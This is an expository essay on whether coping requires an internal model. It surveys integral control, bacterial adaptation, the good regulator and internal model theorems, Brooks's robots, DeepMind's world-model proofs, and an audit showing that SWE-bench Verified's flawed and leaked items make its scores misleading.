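The room loses heat in proportion to the temperature difference between inside and outside, and each unit of heat keeps it one degree warmer than the outdoors. The target is 20 degrees.

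Under *proportional control*, the heat depends only on the present error: u = 4(20 − T). The temperature settles where dT/dt = 0, which gives T = (80 + T_out)/5. That is 16 degrees when it is 0 outside and 14 when it is −10. The room never reaches 20 because at 20 the error is zero and the heater produces no heat.

One remedy is to react more strongly. Raising the multiplier from 4 to 199 brings the room to 19.9 degrees when it is 0 outside. But a thermometer that is off by half a degree would then change the heat by about 100 units, when 20 are enough to hold the room at its target. According to *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), controllers that react to error alone must react very strongly to make the final error small.

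The other remedy is to add a running sum of past errors, z:

u = 4(20 − T) + z, where dz/dt = 4(20 − T).

The sum grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while the room is too warm, so it can settle only when T is exactly 20. By then z equals 20 − T_out, which is 20 when the outside temperature is 0 and 30 when it is −10, and the room reaches 20 degrees in both cases. Engineers call this integral control, a standard part of industrial controllers.

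The sum is arguably a model. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but once the room temperature has settled, anyone who reads z can calculate the temperature outside. The controller also uses z. If a technician raised z from 20 to 30, the room would overheat until the controller had brought z back down.

But z records only how much heat the room needs. If it is 0 degrees outside and somebody opens a window, doubling the rate of heat loss, z settles at 40. It would also settle at 40 with the window shut and −20 degrees outside. The controller can't distinguish these situations or compute the effect of closing the window. So z is at most a record of one quantity, which very few people would call understanding.

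The controller still copes with many problems that its designer need not have listed. If the radiator ages and delivers only 80 per cent of its intended heat, z rises from 20 to 25 and the room stays at 20 degrees. This is a small counterexample to any version of the hypothesis that covers every kind of coping.

The controller copes less well with a shortage of heating capacity. Suppose the heater can supply at most 25 units and the outside temperature drops from 0 to −10 degrees for ten hours. The room cools towards 15 degrees, and the sum z keeps growing although the heater is already at full power. When the outside temperature returns to 0, z is about 200, and the heater runs at full power for almost ten more hours, taking the room to about 25 degrees. Engineers call this integral windup and usually prevent it with an extra rule that stops the sum from growing when the heater reaches its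 limit. The rule works well, but as with the robot's charging rule, the engineer supplies the knowledge behind it.

### The same mechanism in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming in roughly straight runs and tumbling between them to change direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, it tumbles less, so it keeps going the same way. If the concentration then stays high, its tumbling returns to the earlier rate, so it can respond to the next change. According to *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022), successful chemotaxis (movement towards an attractant) depends on this adaptation.

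Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis Through Integral Feedback Control*, explained the adaptation with the same mathematics as the heater. The cell's receptors carry small chemical tags called methyl groups. One enzyme adds tags at a roughly constant rate r, and another removes them only from active receptors. If m is the number of tags and A the receptors' activity, then in simplified form

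dm/dt = r − bA,

where b is a constant. The number of tags can stop changing only when A = r/b, whatever the concentration of the chemical. The tags therefore do the job of the running sum z. More attractant lowers the activity, the cell accumulates tags, and the tags bring the activity back up.

A cell that makes more of one enzyme has a different normal level of activity, but it still returns to that level after a disturbance. Alon, Surette and colleagues had found this pattern in living cells a year earlier, in *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1999). The tags are a record by the same standard as z, because they carry information about recent concentrations and the cell's behaviour depends on them. They carry no information about where the food is or why the concentration changed.

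### The internal model principle

Integral control fully cancels only disturbances that eventually stop changing. If the temperature outside falls steadily by one degree an hour, the room settles at 19.75 degrees. The internal model principle (Francis and Wonham, 1976) explains this limit. A controller can cancel a class of disturbances exactly, and keep doing so when the details of the equipment change, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

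Control theorists describe that process with an equation. A constant disturbance w obeys dw/dt = 0. When the room is on target, the running sum z obeys the same equation, dz/dt = 0. A temperature that rises and falls regularly obeys d²w/dt² = −ω²w, where ω sets the length of the cycle. To cancel a daily cycle exactly, the controller therefore needs a component that oscillates by itself once every 24 hours. The component can adjust to swings of any size, but it could not cancel a 20-hour cycle exactly.

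Wonham's 2018 version strips the principle down to sets and functions. It has four conditions:

- From any starting point, the whole system ends up in a pattern that the outside signal determines.
- Regulation is perfect, so in that pattern the error is exactly zero.
- The controller responds only to error, and therefore runs on its own while the error is zero.
- The controller's states distinguish everything about the outside signal that matters, a condition called detectability.

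Let α_E move the outside process one step forward, α_C move the controller one step forward, and γ give the controller state that accompanies each outside state. Under the four conditions, γ assigns different controller states to different outside states, and

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α_E(x)).

If the controller starts in the state that matches the outside world, the two still match after both move forward. In that sense the controller runs a copy of the outside process. Wonham also sketches a stronger version, which derives the third condition. If regulation stays perfect while the properties of the environment and the equipment vary widely enough, the controller must both respond to error and contain the copy.

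This proof shows that perfect regulation requires a model. Most practical coping is only approximate, so the proof supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. For example, if the outside temperature swings by five degrees either side of its average each day, integral control alone keeps the room within about 0.3 degrees of 20. Nobody in the room would notice the variation, and the controller contains no copy of the daily cycle.

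Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question the other conditions too. They point out that a controller holding a noisy system within some margin must keep reacting to the noise, so it never runs on its own, and the usual proof doesn't apply. This gap is serious because noise is one of the four pressures. They also find it hard to justify the classic version's assumption that each state of the environment fixes the state of everything else. They stress that the "model" in the theorem is a map between two systems, which exists in the theorist's description and need not be a mechanism inside the controller.

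Even where the principle applies, the copy reproduces only the pattern of the disturbance. The component that oscillates every 24 hours contains no information about the sun. Wonham himself says that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves open the questions of learning and problem-solving.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made a much broader claim. They considered a regulator whose responses R combine with events S in the rest of the system to produce outcomes Z. They called regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measured by entropy:

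H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

This is zero when the outcome is always the same.

For example, suppose half of all days are cold. A regulator heats the room on nine out of ten cold days, and on mild days the room is always comfortable. The room is comfortable 95 per cent of the time and chilly 5 per cent, which gives an entropy of about 0.29 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero. More generally, whenever a regulator's varying responses to one event lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring one of those outcomes. An optimal regulator's responses to any one event therefore all lead to the same outcome.

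An optimal regulator might still choose at random between two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby treat this as needless complexity. Without it, the regulator has exactly one response to each event, so its response is a function of the system's state, h: S → R.

That function is all they prove, and it is much weaker than the title. The function h can discard almost everything about the system. If heating is the best response to every event, a heater that is permanently on satisfies the theorem. Yet Conant and Ashby say in their abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic with the system", which would normally mean that the two match part for part. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models at all, and say only that these are unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a room that is always freezing has zero entropy.

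Wentworth (2021) adds two objections in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. First, the proof assumes that the regulator receives perfect information about the system's state, in which case a device that copied its input to its output would count as a model. Second, when the regulator has to infer the state from other data, one can show only that it behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then selected a response, though its internal workings could be completely different.

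Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator must store something like a model. Information must arrive in at least two batches, there must be a reason to store as little of the first batch as possible, and the second batch must determine which of many different problems the regulator faces. Suppose the robot passes through a corridor in the morning and doesn't learn until the afternoon which call it must answer. To choose optimally whatever the call, it has to remember everything about the corridor that could matter for some call. If memory is scarce, it should remember nothing else. Wentworth proves that the information it keeps is equivalent to the probabilities of the corridor's possible states, given what the robot saw.

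This argument is better than the original because it concerns what the system stores. It also connects the need for a model to a shortage of memory, one of the four pressures. But it still assumes optimal decisions, and the system stores only a record of the state with its uncertainties. Richens and colleagues (2025) have tried to prove a result about transition models, also starting from competence at many tasks.

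Conant and Ashby also distinguished responding to the cause of a disturbance from responding to the resulting error, and this distinction holds despite the criticism. The heated room's controller reacts only after the room has cooled. When icy air blows over a cow's skin, the cow's nervous system increases heat production before its blood has cooled, and its blood temperature may even rise. Responding to the cause is faster, but it requires some link between cold skin and coming heat loss. Evolution could supply that link as a fixed reflex.

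### Models that only an observer sees

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, but they change what "having a model" means. An observer first decides which combinations of agent state x and environment state y count as good. The observer then finds a set K of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside it. Whenever the agent is in state x, the observer can attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

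ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input. So one can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

A doorstop passes this test. It has only one state, so the observer always attributes the same belief to it, roughly that things are as they should be. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with each clue to reflect what the detective has found out. Many real systems lie in between.

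They sensibly conclude, contrary to Conant and Ashby, that designers need not start by building a model. If the hypothesis counted models that exist only in an observer's interpretation, it would be true even of doorstops.

### Brooks's robots

Brooks made the best-known case against internal models in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). He wanted robots that would respond promptly to changes, pursue several goals, and lose their abilities only gradually as their surroundings changed. This is close to what "coping" means in the hypothesis, and he thought robots could achieve it without a central model.

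His argument starts with evolution, which took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and fish, but a tiny fraction of that time to get from apes to writing and expert knowledge. He inferred that moving and sensing in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once those abilities are in place.

Brooks thought AI researchers had mostly skipped the hard part, which was deciding which facts about a messy room mattered. They did that work themselves and gave their programs tidy descriptions to reason about, such as a chair being something a person can sit on. Brooks proposed building complete robots from the beginning, testing them in ordinary rooms, and adding one ability at a time. Each ability would connect sensors directly to motors. He argued that a robot that can look at the world whenever it needs to can use the world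 as its own model, which, unlike a stored description, is never out of date.

His first robot of this kind had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things and moved it away from anything that approached. The second made it wander by choosing a new direction every so often. The third picked out distant places and steered towards them. The higher layers could override the lower ones, but the lower ones kept running, so the robot still dodged people while heading for the far end of a room.

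Jonathan Connell, working with Brooks, built a robot called Herbert that collected drink cans from offices. One part of its software drove it up to a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when its own software detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between the fingers. The parts coordinated by sensing the results of each other's actions. Brooks maintained that any central model or plan in such a robot exists only in an observer's mind, a view very close to that of Virgo and colleagues.

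The robots did store some information. The first one had to keep track of where it was heading so that it could return to its course after dodging somebody, which is a record in the weak sense. But the robots had no transition model or causal model, and they still handled unreliable sonar and people walking about. That is good evidence against the premise that a robot needs a causal model for every situation its designers failed to list.

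The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that this approach suits tasks in which the situation in front of the robot is enough to determine a good next move. It is much less suited to anticipating what other agents will do, preparing for events beyond the reach of the sensors, or following advice. Herbert had little need to do these things in its offices, because cans stay where people leave them and a wrong turn wastes only a few seconds.

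Even returning to a place out of sight seems to require an internal model. Maja Matarić, also in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Toto that made a map of the landmarks it visited so that it could go back to them. The map was spread across many small behaviours and no central planner read it, so it fitted Brooks's style of engineering. But it was still an internal model, and Toto used it to choose its route.

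The hospital robot with a 12 per cent battery and nine calls waiting faces the kind of problem Kirsh described. It can sense its charge and the corridor ahead, but it can't sense whether it has enough charge to reach Ward 6 and return to the charger. It has to predict that, or follow a rule from somebody who has already predicted it.

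## Proofs linking capability to an internal model

The hospital robot can cope with one low battery by following a rule that an engineer worked out in advance. It is harder to see how such rules could cover hundreds of different errands, or every possible change to the building. Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that make this intuition precise. The theorems assume a regret bound, a guarantee that a system does at most a stated amount worse than the best possible system. This is a weaker assumption than the perfect performance required by the internal model principle. From the regret bound, the researchers derive what information the system must have acquired.

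### Adapting to changed conditions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies a system that makes a decision, possibly after observing part of its environment. A utility function scores each combination of decision and environment state. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between a lift and a ramp before it can see whether the lift is running. Compared with the ramp, taking the lift saves four minutes if it is running and wastes six if it is not.

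Richens and Everitt then consider distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use. They model each shift as an intervention that fixes a variable at some value, moves it by a constant amount or flips it from yes to no, without regard to any other variable. They also allow mixtures of interventions, with one occurring with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Random noise is a mixture of small movements, and hiding some of the system's inputs also counts as a shift.

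The system knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under it. This makes the theorem stronger, because a system that adapts to unannounced shifts could also adapt to announced ones by ignoring the announcement. If π_σ is the system's policy under shift σ and π*_σ is the best policy, the regret bound is

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ.

With δ = 0.5, the robot loses at most half a minute on average compared with the best choice, whatever the shift.

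An investigator who knows the utilities can now learn about the building by watching only the robot's choices. Say the hospital has a power-saving mode, and she wants to know p, the probability that the lift is broken when somebody switches the mode on. The lift's expected advantage is then 4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p minutes. To measure it, she tells the robot that somebody will switch the mode on and, with probability 1 − q, will also break the lift. The expected advantage becomes

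q(4 − 10p) − 6(1 − q).

When q = 0 the lift is certainly broken, so the robot takes the ramp. As q rises, an optimal robot switches to the lift at q = 0.6/(1 − p). If it switches at q = 0.75, then p = 0.2.

She repeats the procedure with the mode off. If the robot now changes its choice at about 0.63, the probability of a broken lift is only 0.05, so the mode must affect the lift. She could not have established this from records of the mode and lift faults occurring together, because the faults might have been triggering the mode.

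Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, an optimal system's choices across all the mixtures determine the full causal model of everything that influences the utility, including variables the system can't observe. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that makes delivery times more erratic without changing their average.

The investigator learns less from an imperfect robot. If δ is half a minute, the robot may change its choice anywhere between about q = 0.69 and q = 0.81 with the mode on, so she can only tell that p is between 0.13 and 0.26. With the mode off, she can tell that it is between 0 and 0.12. These ranges are barely separate, and if δ were a full minute they would overlap, so she could not tell whether the mode affects the lift. In the general theorem, the possible error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may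 be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to choose well under these shifts.

They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where "understanding" means learning a causal model. This conclusion is close to the hypothesis and is the best support so far for the premise that adapting requires knowledge of causes.

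The theorem also implies that, without further assumptions, a system can't learn to handle every shift from records alone, however many it has. Records generally aren't enough to determine what causes what, as with the dimmed corridor lights.

But the theorem doesn't apply to tasks in which one policy is best under all conditions. If the robot can see whether the lift is running, it can take the lift when it runs and the ramp when it doesn't. That rule is best whatever happens to the power supply, and it requires no causal model. Brooks's robots also looked at the world instead of predicting it. This strategy fails when the robot can't see what matters in time, for instance because the sign on the lift is broken.

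The robot also doesn't need to know beforehand how the mode affects the lift if it can practise after each change. If it tries both routes for a week, its eventual choices will still encode that effect, but it will have learned about it after the change. Richens and Everitt therefore concentrate on systems that adapt without retraining. Their result fits the narrower premise that *fast and safe* adaptation requires a model of causes.

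The 2024 theorem also assumes that the system's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. It therefore covers a program that labels X-rays or a robot choosing a lift it can't break, but not a robot that opens doors, or most of robotics. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to the excluded cases because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proof.

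### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows actions to change the environment but assumes that its rules stay fixed. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the system always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The investigator wants to recover the transition model, and P is the probability in that model that she is estimating.

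The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. If the system must achieve n such goals in order, the combined goal has depth n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

A system has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. (Here δ is a proportion, whereas in the 2024 theorem it was an amount of utility.)

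Suppose the investigator wants to know the probability that pressing a wall plate opens the fire door. She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- beep, then press the plate on 50 occasions, with the door opening at most k times;
- flash a light, then press the plate on 50 occasions, with the door opening more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can only bet on one of the alternatives, and its first action shows which. The investigator asks the same question for each k from 0 to 50. When k is 0, the robot flashes its light if it expects the door to open fairly often. When k is 50, it beeps, because the door can't open more than 50 times. An optimal robot changes from flashing to beeping at the median number of openings, which is 25 if P = 0.5. The investigator then divides 25 by 50 to estimate P.

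Each press uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pressing the plate, and another for the result. The opening signal adds one more, so a goal with 50 presses has depth 101.

A robot with a failure rate above zero may switch a little early or late. It can't switch very early or very late, because it would then be betting on an alternative much less likely than the other. Richens and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit how far the switch can be from the average number of openings, and obtain

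|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P̂ is the estimate. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

This formula is cautious because it has to cover every case. At k = 24, the chances of "at most" and "more than" are about 44 and 56 per cent. If the robot bet on "at most", it would have only about 80 per cent of the best possible chance, which is lower than its failure rate allows. At k = 25 the chances are reversed. The robot must therefore switch at exactly 25, and the estimate is perfect.

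The error in the formula depends heavily on depth. When P = 0.5, a robot with a failure rate of 90 per cent at depth 101 could leave an error of 0.22, but with the same failure rate at depth 10,001, the error would be at most 0.022. A robot with a failure rate of 10 per cent that is reliable only up to depth 5 could leave an error of 0.37, so the estimate would give hardly any information.

The extreme case is a system with only immediate goals, where the desired state must follow directly from the first action. Richens and colleagues prove that such a system can be optimal without its policy placing any limit on any transition probability. To open the door at the next step, the robot only needs to know that pressing the plate is at least as good as any other action, not whether the plate works 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. This agrees with what Brooks's simpler robots achieved.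 A system can therefore cope with a pressure without a transition model if a good immediate response is always enough.

### Rare events

Suppose pressing the plate also sets off the fire alarm one time in a hundred. With P = 0.01, and n and δ as before, the bound on the error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The chance of no alarm in 50 presses is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so an optimal robot will bet on "at most 0 alarms", as it would if alarms were impossible. The investigator will then estimate the probability as zero.

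A robot that presses the plate 200 times a day would set off two alarms a day on average. Its designers would want it to know about them, but this proof doesn't guarantee that it does. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that, for any finite depth, the system may not need to learn some improbable transitions. When P = 0.01, the bound would fall to 0.001 only if the robot kept its failure rate of 10 per cent up to a depth of about 22,000, or 11,000 presses. This is a serious gap in the case for the hypothesis, because many of the situations designers fail to prepare for are rare.

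Competence at *every* goal of depth 101 could require more knowledge than the formula implies. For example, the investigator could offer a choice between an alarm on the next press, which has a 1 per cent chance, and seven door openings in a row, which have a chance of 0.5⁷, or about 0.78 per cent. A robot that treated alarms as impossible would choose the openings and get only 78 per cent of the best possible chance, so its failure rate would exceed 10 per cent. But the proof uses only the questions about counts, and a robot can answer all of those well while ignoring the alarm.

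### Recovering a model in a simulation

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from about 0.16 for the agents with the least training to about 0.03 for those with the most.

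The theorem assumes a failure rate below 100 per cent for every goal, but every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since real systems also perform unevenly across goals.

But each of these agents had an explicit transition model and planned with it. The method had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from choices. It isn't evidence that systems trained without an explicit model develop one, which is the disputed claim. A more informative test would apply the method to such a system and compare the results with the true probabilities.

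### New goals and new conditions

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in an environment requires strictly more knowledge of it than achieving new goals does. Suppose a warning lamp and a motor fault in the lift always appear at the same instant. A transition model gives the probability that both appear, which is enough to plan for any goal as long as nothing about the lift changes. But if an electrician disconnects the lamp, the robot needs to know that the fault causes the light and not the other way round. The researchers point out that transition probabilities generally don't determine this.

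The premise about causes concerns a robot that acts in a changing building. The 2024 theorem allows the building to change but excludes actions that affect the score by altering the building. The 2025 theorem covers such actions, but only when the building's rules stay fixed. A robot that faces both difficulties would presumably need at least as much knowledge as one that faces only one of them, but neither theorem proves this.

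### Later theorems

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that a robot can't entirely avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random. The investigator now looks at which alternative the robot chooses more often. The failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin for every either-or question would always have at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.12 when P = 0.5, and about 0.05 when P = 0.01.

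Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the system must be good at. The alternative "at most 25 openings in 50 presses" covers about 600 trillion sequences. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row. If a perfect robot chooses the first, Pʳ must be at least (1 − P)ˢ, and enough of these comparisons determine P.

The most surprising extension covers systems that can't see the true state. It holds even if every state looks the same, so a robot with no working sensors must still encode the probability that the door opens. This is because the goals have no deadline. The robot only needs to know which alternative is more likely. After its opening signal, it can act optimally by moving at random until it happens to reach the door and press the plate 50 times.

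Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The goals refer to true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without noticing. If they referred only to what the robot observes, an optimal robot might not need to know the transition probabilities at all. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension therefore has little bearing on noisy sensors in a hospital, where a robot has to use its readings and can't wander about until it succeeds.

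Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any system is competent enough for the 2025 theorem to be useful. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100 per cent, an imperfect system whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, a system that achieves 99 per cent of the best possible chance of success at each of 500 independent steps has less than 1 per cent of the best possible chance of completing them all.

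This undermines the suggestion that one can recover an arbitrarily accurate model from a mediocre system by setting deeper goals, since the failure rate will not stay constant as the depth grows. It doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth.

Lu and colleagues replace the general guarantee with guarantees about single transitions. They use goals whose best chance of success depends on only one transition, such as logging in to a website before a purchase. If a system has a low failure rate on those goals, its choices give a good estimate of that transition's probability, even if the system is badly wrong about the rest of the environment. Part of the possible error shrinks as the goals get deeper, but another part depends on the failure rate and stays at about 0.03 for a failure rate of δ = 0.1 and a transition probability of P = 0.5.

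This is a more realistic picture of what systems know, and it fits a hypothesis about understanding only what is relevant to a given pressure. Its practical drawback is that the certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so an evaluator can certify only transitions she has already measured.

### Encoding a model without using it

Under the working definition, understanding requires both having an accurate model and using it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a policy *encodes* a world model. They don't claim that the system uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

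A simple look-up robot shows how large the difference is. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. For each one, a table can store the correct opening signal for every k from 0 to 50, which takes 102,000 entries. Another 400 entries can specify which action to take in each state to reach any chosen state. This robot would answer all the questions about counts as well as any robot could. By the theorem's standard, it would contain an accurate world model that an investigator could extract.

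The robot can use its table only to place bets. A defender might still call the table a transition model in an unusual notation, because the 51 entries for a transition amount to one number, the point at which the signal changes, and the robot relies on that number when it bets. But if a nurse asked which of two routes to Ward 6 was more likely to succeed, the table would have no entry for the question, and the robot couldn't combine its stored probabilities into an answer.

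A table for *all* goals of depth 101 would be far too big to build, for the same reason that Block's conversation table would be. Any real robot that handled all of them would have to compute its answers, and a transition model is the obvious thing to compute them from. This is a reasonable argument that very general systems use models. But it assumes limited memory and competence at a huge range of goals, and the proof uses neither assumption.

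Richens and colleagues work with policies because this requires no access to a system's internal activity, which companies often keep private. It also avoids the risk that a program searching that activity for a model may supply some of the structure it finds. They add that if a system acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same questions will recover those beliefs, even if they are false. That version assumes that the system has a model, so it can't help to prove the hypothesis.

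They also object to tests that alter a representation, such as the corridor test. They argue that assuming behaviour will change consistently practically assumes a causal model already, so the test risks circularity. The objection is fair when an argument takes that consistency for granted, but an investigator who observes the robot changing its route isn't reasoning in a circle, because she has measured the effect.

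The theorem is more convincing as a claim about learning. A training process can't produce a policy that is nearly optimal for many long goals without somehow taking in the information in a transition model. Richens and colleagues infer that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is well supported as a claim about information, and it counts against the idea that a very general system could avoid learning how its environment works. But the information might still come from an engineer who understood the environment and wrote the policy by hand, so the machine itself would not need to understand it.

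### The four pressures in the theorems

The 2025 theorem does not directly model any of the four pressures. Its goals are exact formulas, so the robot never has to work out what "quickly" means. The robot observes the true state without noise. It handles one goal at a time and has unlimited time to compute, which excludes overload. Attempts use up no resources, and "eventually" sets no deadline. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out a battery that dies where nobody will recharge it.

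Goals can include some of these pressures, such as scarce resources. If the state includes the battery's charge, and somebody always rescues a stranded robot, "reach Ward 6 and then the charger before the battery runs out" can be a goal. A robot that did nearly as well as possible on many long goals of this kind would have to encode how likely each stretch of corridor is to drain the battery. Richens and colleagues expect systems to need more knowledge in realistic environments, where they see only part of the state. That may well be true, but Cifuentes's results suggest that it depends on how the goals are defined.

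The 2024 theorem is more relevant, because its shifts include added noise and missing inputs. But to recover the whole causal model, the investigator needs a robot that adapts to every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. A robot that copes only with dust on its scanner adapts to far fewer changes, and it might do so with just a filter. Richens and Everitt expect systems that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal model. This is plausible, but they don't prove how much less.

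A shortage of computing time is the hardest pressure to cover with these theorems. Both compare the system with the best possible policy and put no limit on the computation needed to find it. A robot that answers nine calls sensibly in the one second it has may still fall well short of that standard. It would have coped in the ordinary sense, but neither theorem would imply anything about whether it had a model.

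## How understanding is measured, and how that differs from a benchmark score

The theorems describe what any sufficiently competent system must have learned, but an engineer with a particular robot needs to find out what that robot has learned. She will probably start with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems.

Suppose she tests the robot on 500 deliveries and it completes 400. If she drew those deliveries at random from the kind it will make in use, she can expect it to complete about 80 per cent of future ones, give or take three or four percentage points. This forecast is equally justified whether the robot uses a table of stored responses or an accurate model of the hospital. But it covers only deliveries like those in the test. If none of the 500 took place during a power cut, she can't infer from the score that the robot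 will complete 80 per cent during one.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that when earlier programs classified X-rays well, researchers did not infer that the programs understood vision. But researchers now often treat a language model's exam result as evidence that it understands the subject, as they would for a student.

### How a score can mislead

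A system can score well by using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. If every urgent order in the robot's test came from the same two wards, its software might have learned to hurry for those wards without learning to recognise urgency. More test deliveries from the same records wouldn't reveal this, because the cue would work on them too, but the cue would fail when an urgent order came from a third ward.

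A system may also have seen the test items in training, and the items may be faulty. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault or missing feature and the code from before the repair, then writes a change that must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI selected these tasks in 2024 from a set of 1,699, after three engineers had reviewed each one.

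OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so a working repair with any other name failed.
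- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra functions. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent they found flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But those 82 flawed problems are about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

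OpenAI also used its model GPT-5 to question three other models and find out whether they had seen the problems before. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official repairs. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only that problem's identification code.

This kind of exposure helps a model more when test items are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced such a parameter. Passing such an item is better evidence that the model has seen the answer than that it can program. An equally skilled model without the exposure would score lower.

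The audit doesn't show how many points exposure adds to any model's score, so high-scoring models may still be good programmers. But the score is no longer a good way to tell skill from memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the best models' score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

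### Four tests of one phenomenon

Even a benchmark with no faults or leaks would justify only a forecast about similar tasks. Bieger and Thórisson propose testing understanding by examining a system's knowledge of one phenomenon in four ways, which they illustrate with their adder circuit.

*Prediction* includes inferring earlier and simultaneous states as well as later ones. If a gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, the system can infer both inputs from an output of 1. An output of 0 leaves three possibilities, and a good answer lists them with suitable confidence. *Achieving goals* might mean making one output equal 1 within ten time steps while an internal signal stays at 0. The system controls only two of the three inputs, so it must watch the third and use the circuit's delays to work out when to act.

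*Explanation* requires selecting the causes that matter. For example, if one input of the gate has been 1 all along and the other has just changed to 1, the second input's change explains the new output. Printing everything the system knows would not be an acceptable answer. *Re-creation* means building the phenomenon from other materials or producing a sufficient model of it. A system that understands the gates should, for instance, be able to build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

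Bieger and Thórisson accept that a system might pass some of these tests without understanding, but think it unlikely to pass all four. That judgement is reasonable for a machine that learns about the adder only by experimenting with it. It is less convincing for a language model, which may have been trained on dozens of textbooks that give and explain the OR-gate construction. Their suggestion of changing the situation helps here. For example, they would ask a system that knows tennis how to play it in near-weightlessness, which a memorised explanation is unlikely to cover.

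Failure is also hard to interpret. A system with an accurate model may still fail because it is bad at reasoning backwards with the model or putting it into words. The examiner also has to understand the phenomenon well to write the tests, so the tests are difficult to use for situations that designers have not foreseen. The paper is a proposal and contains no results from any system.

### Defining a concept and applying it

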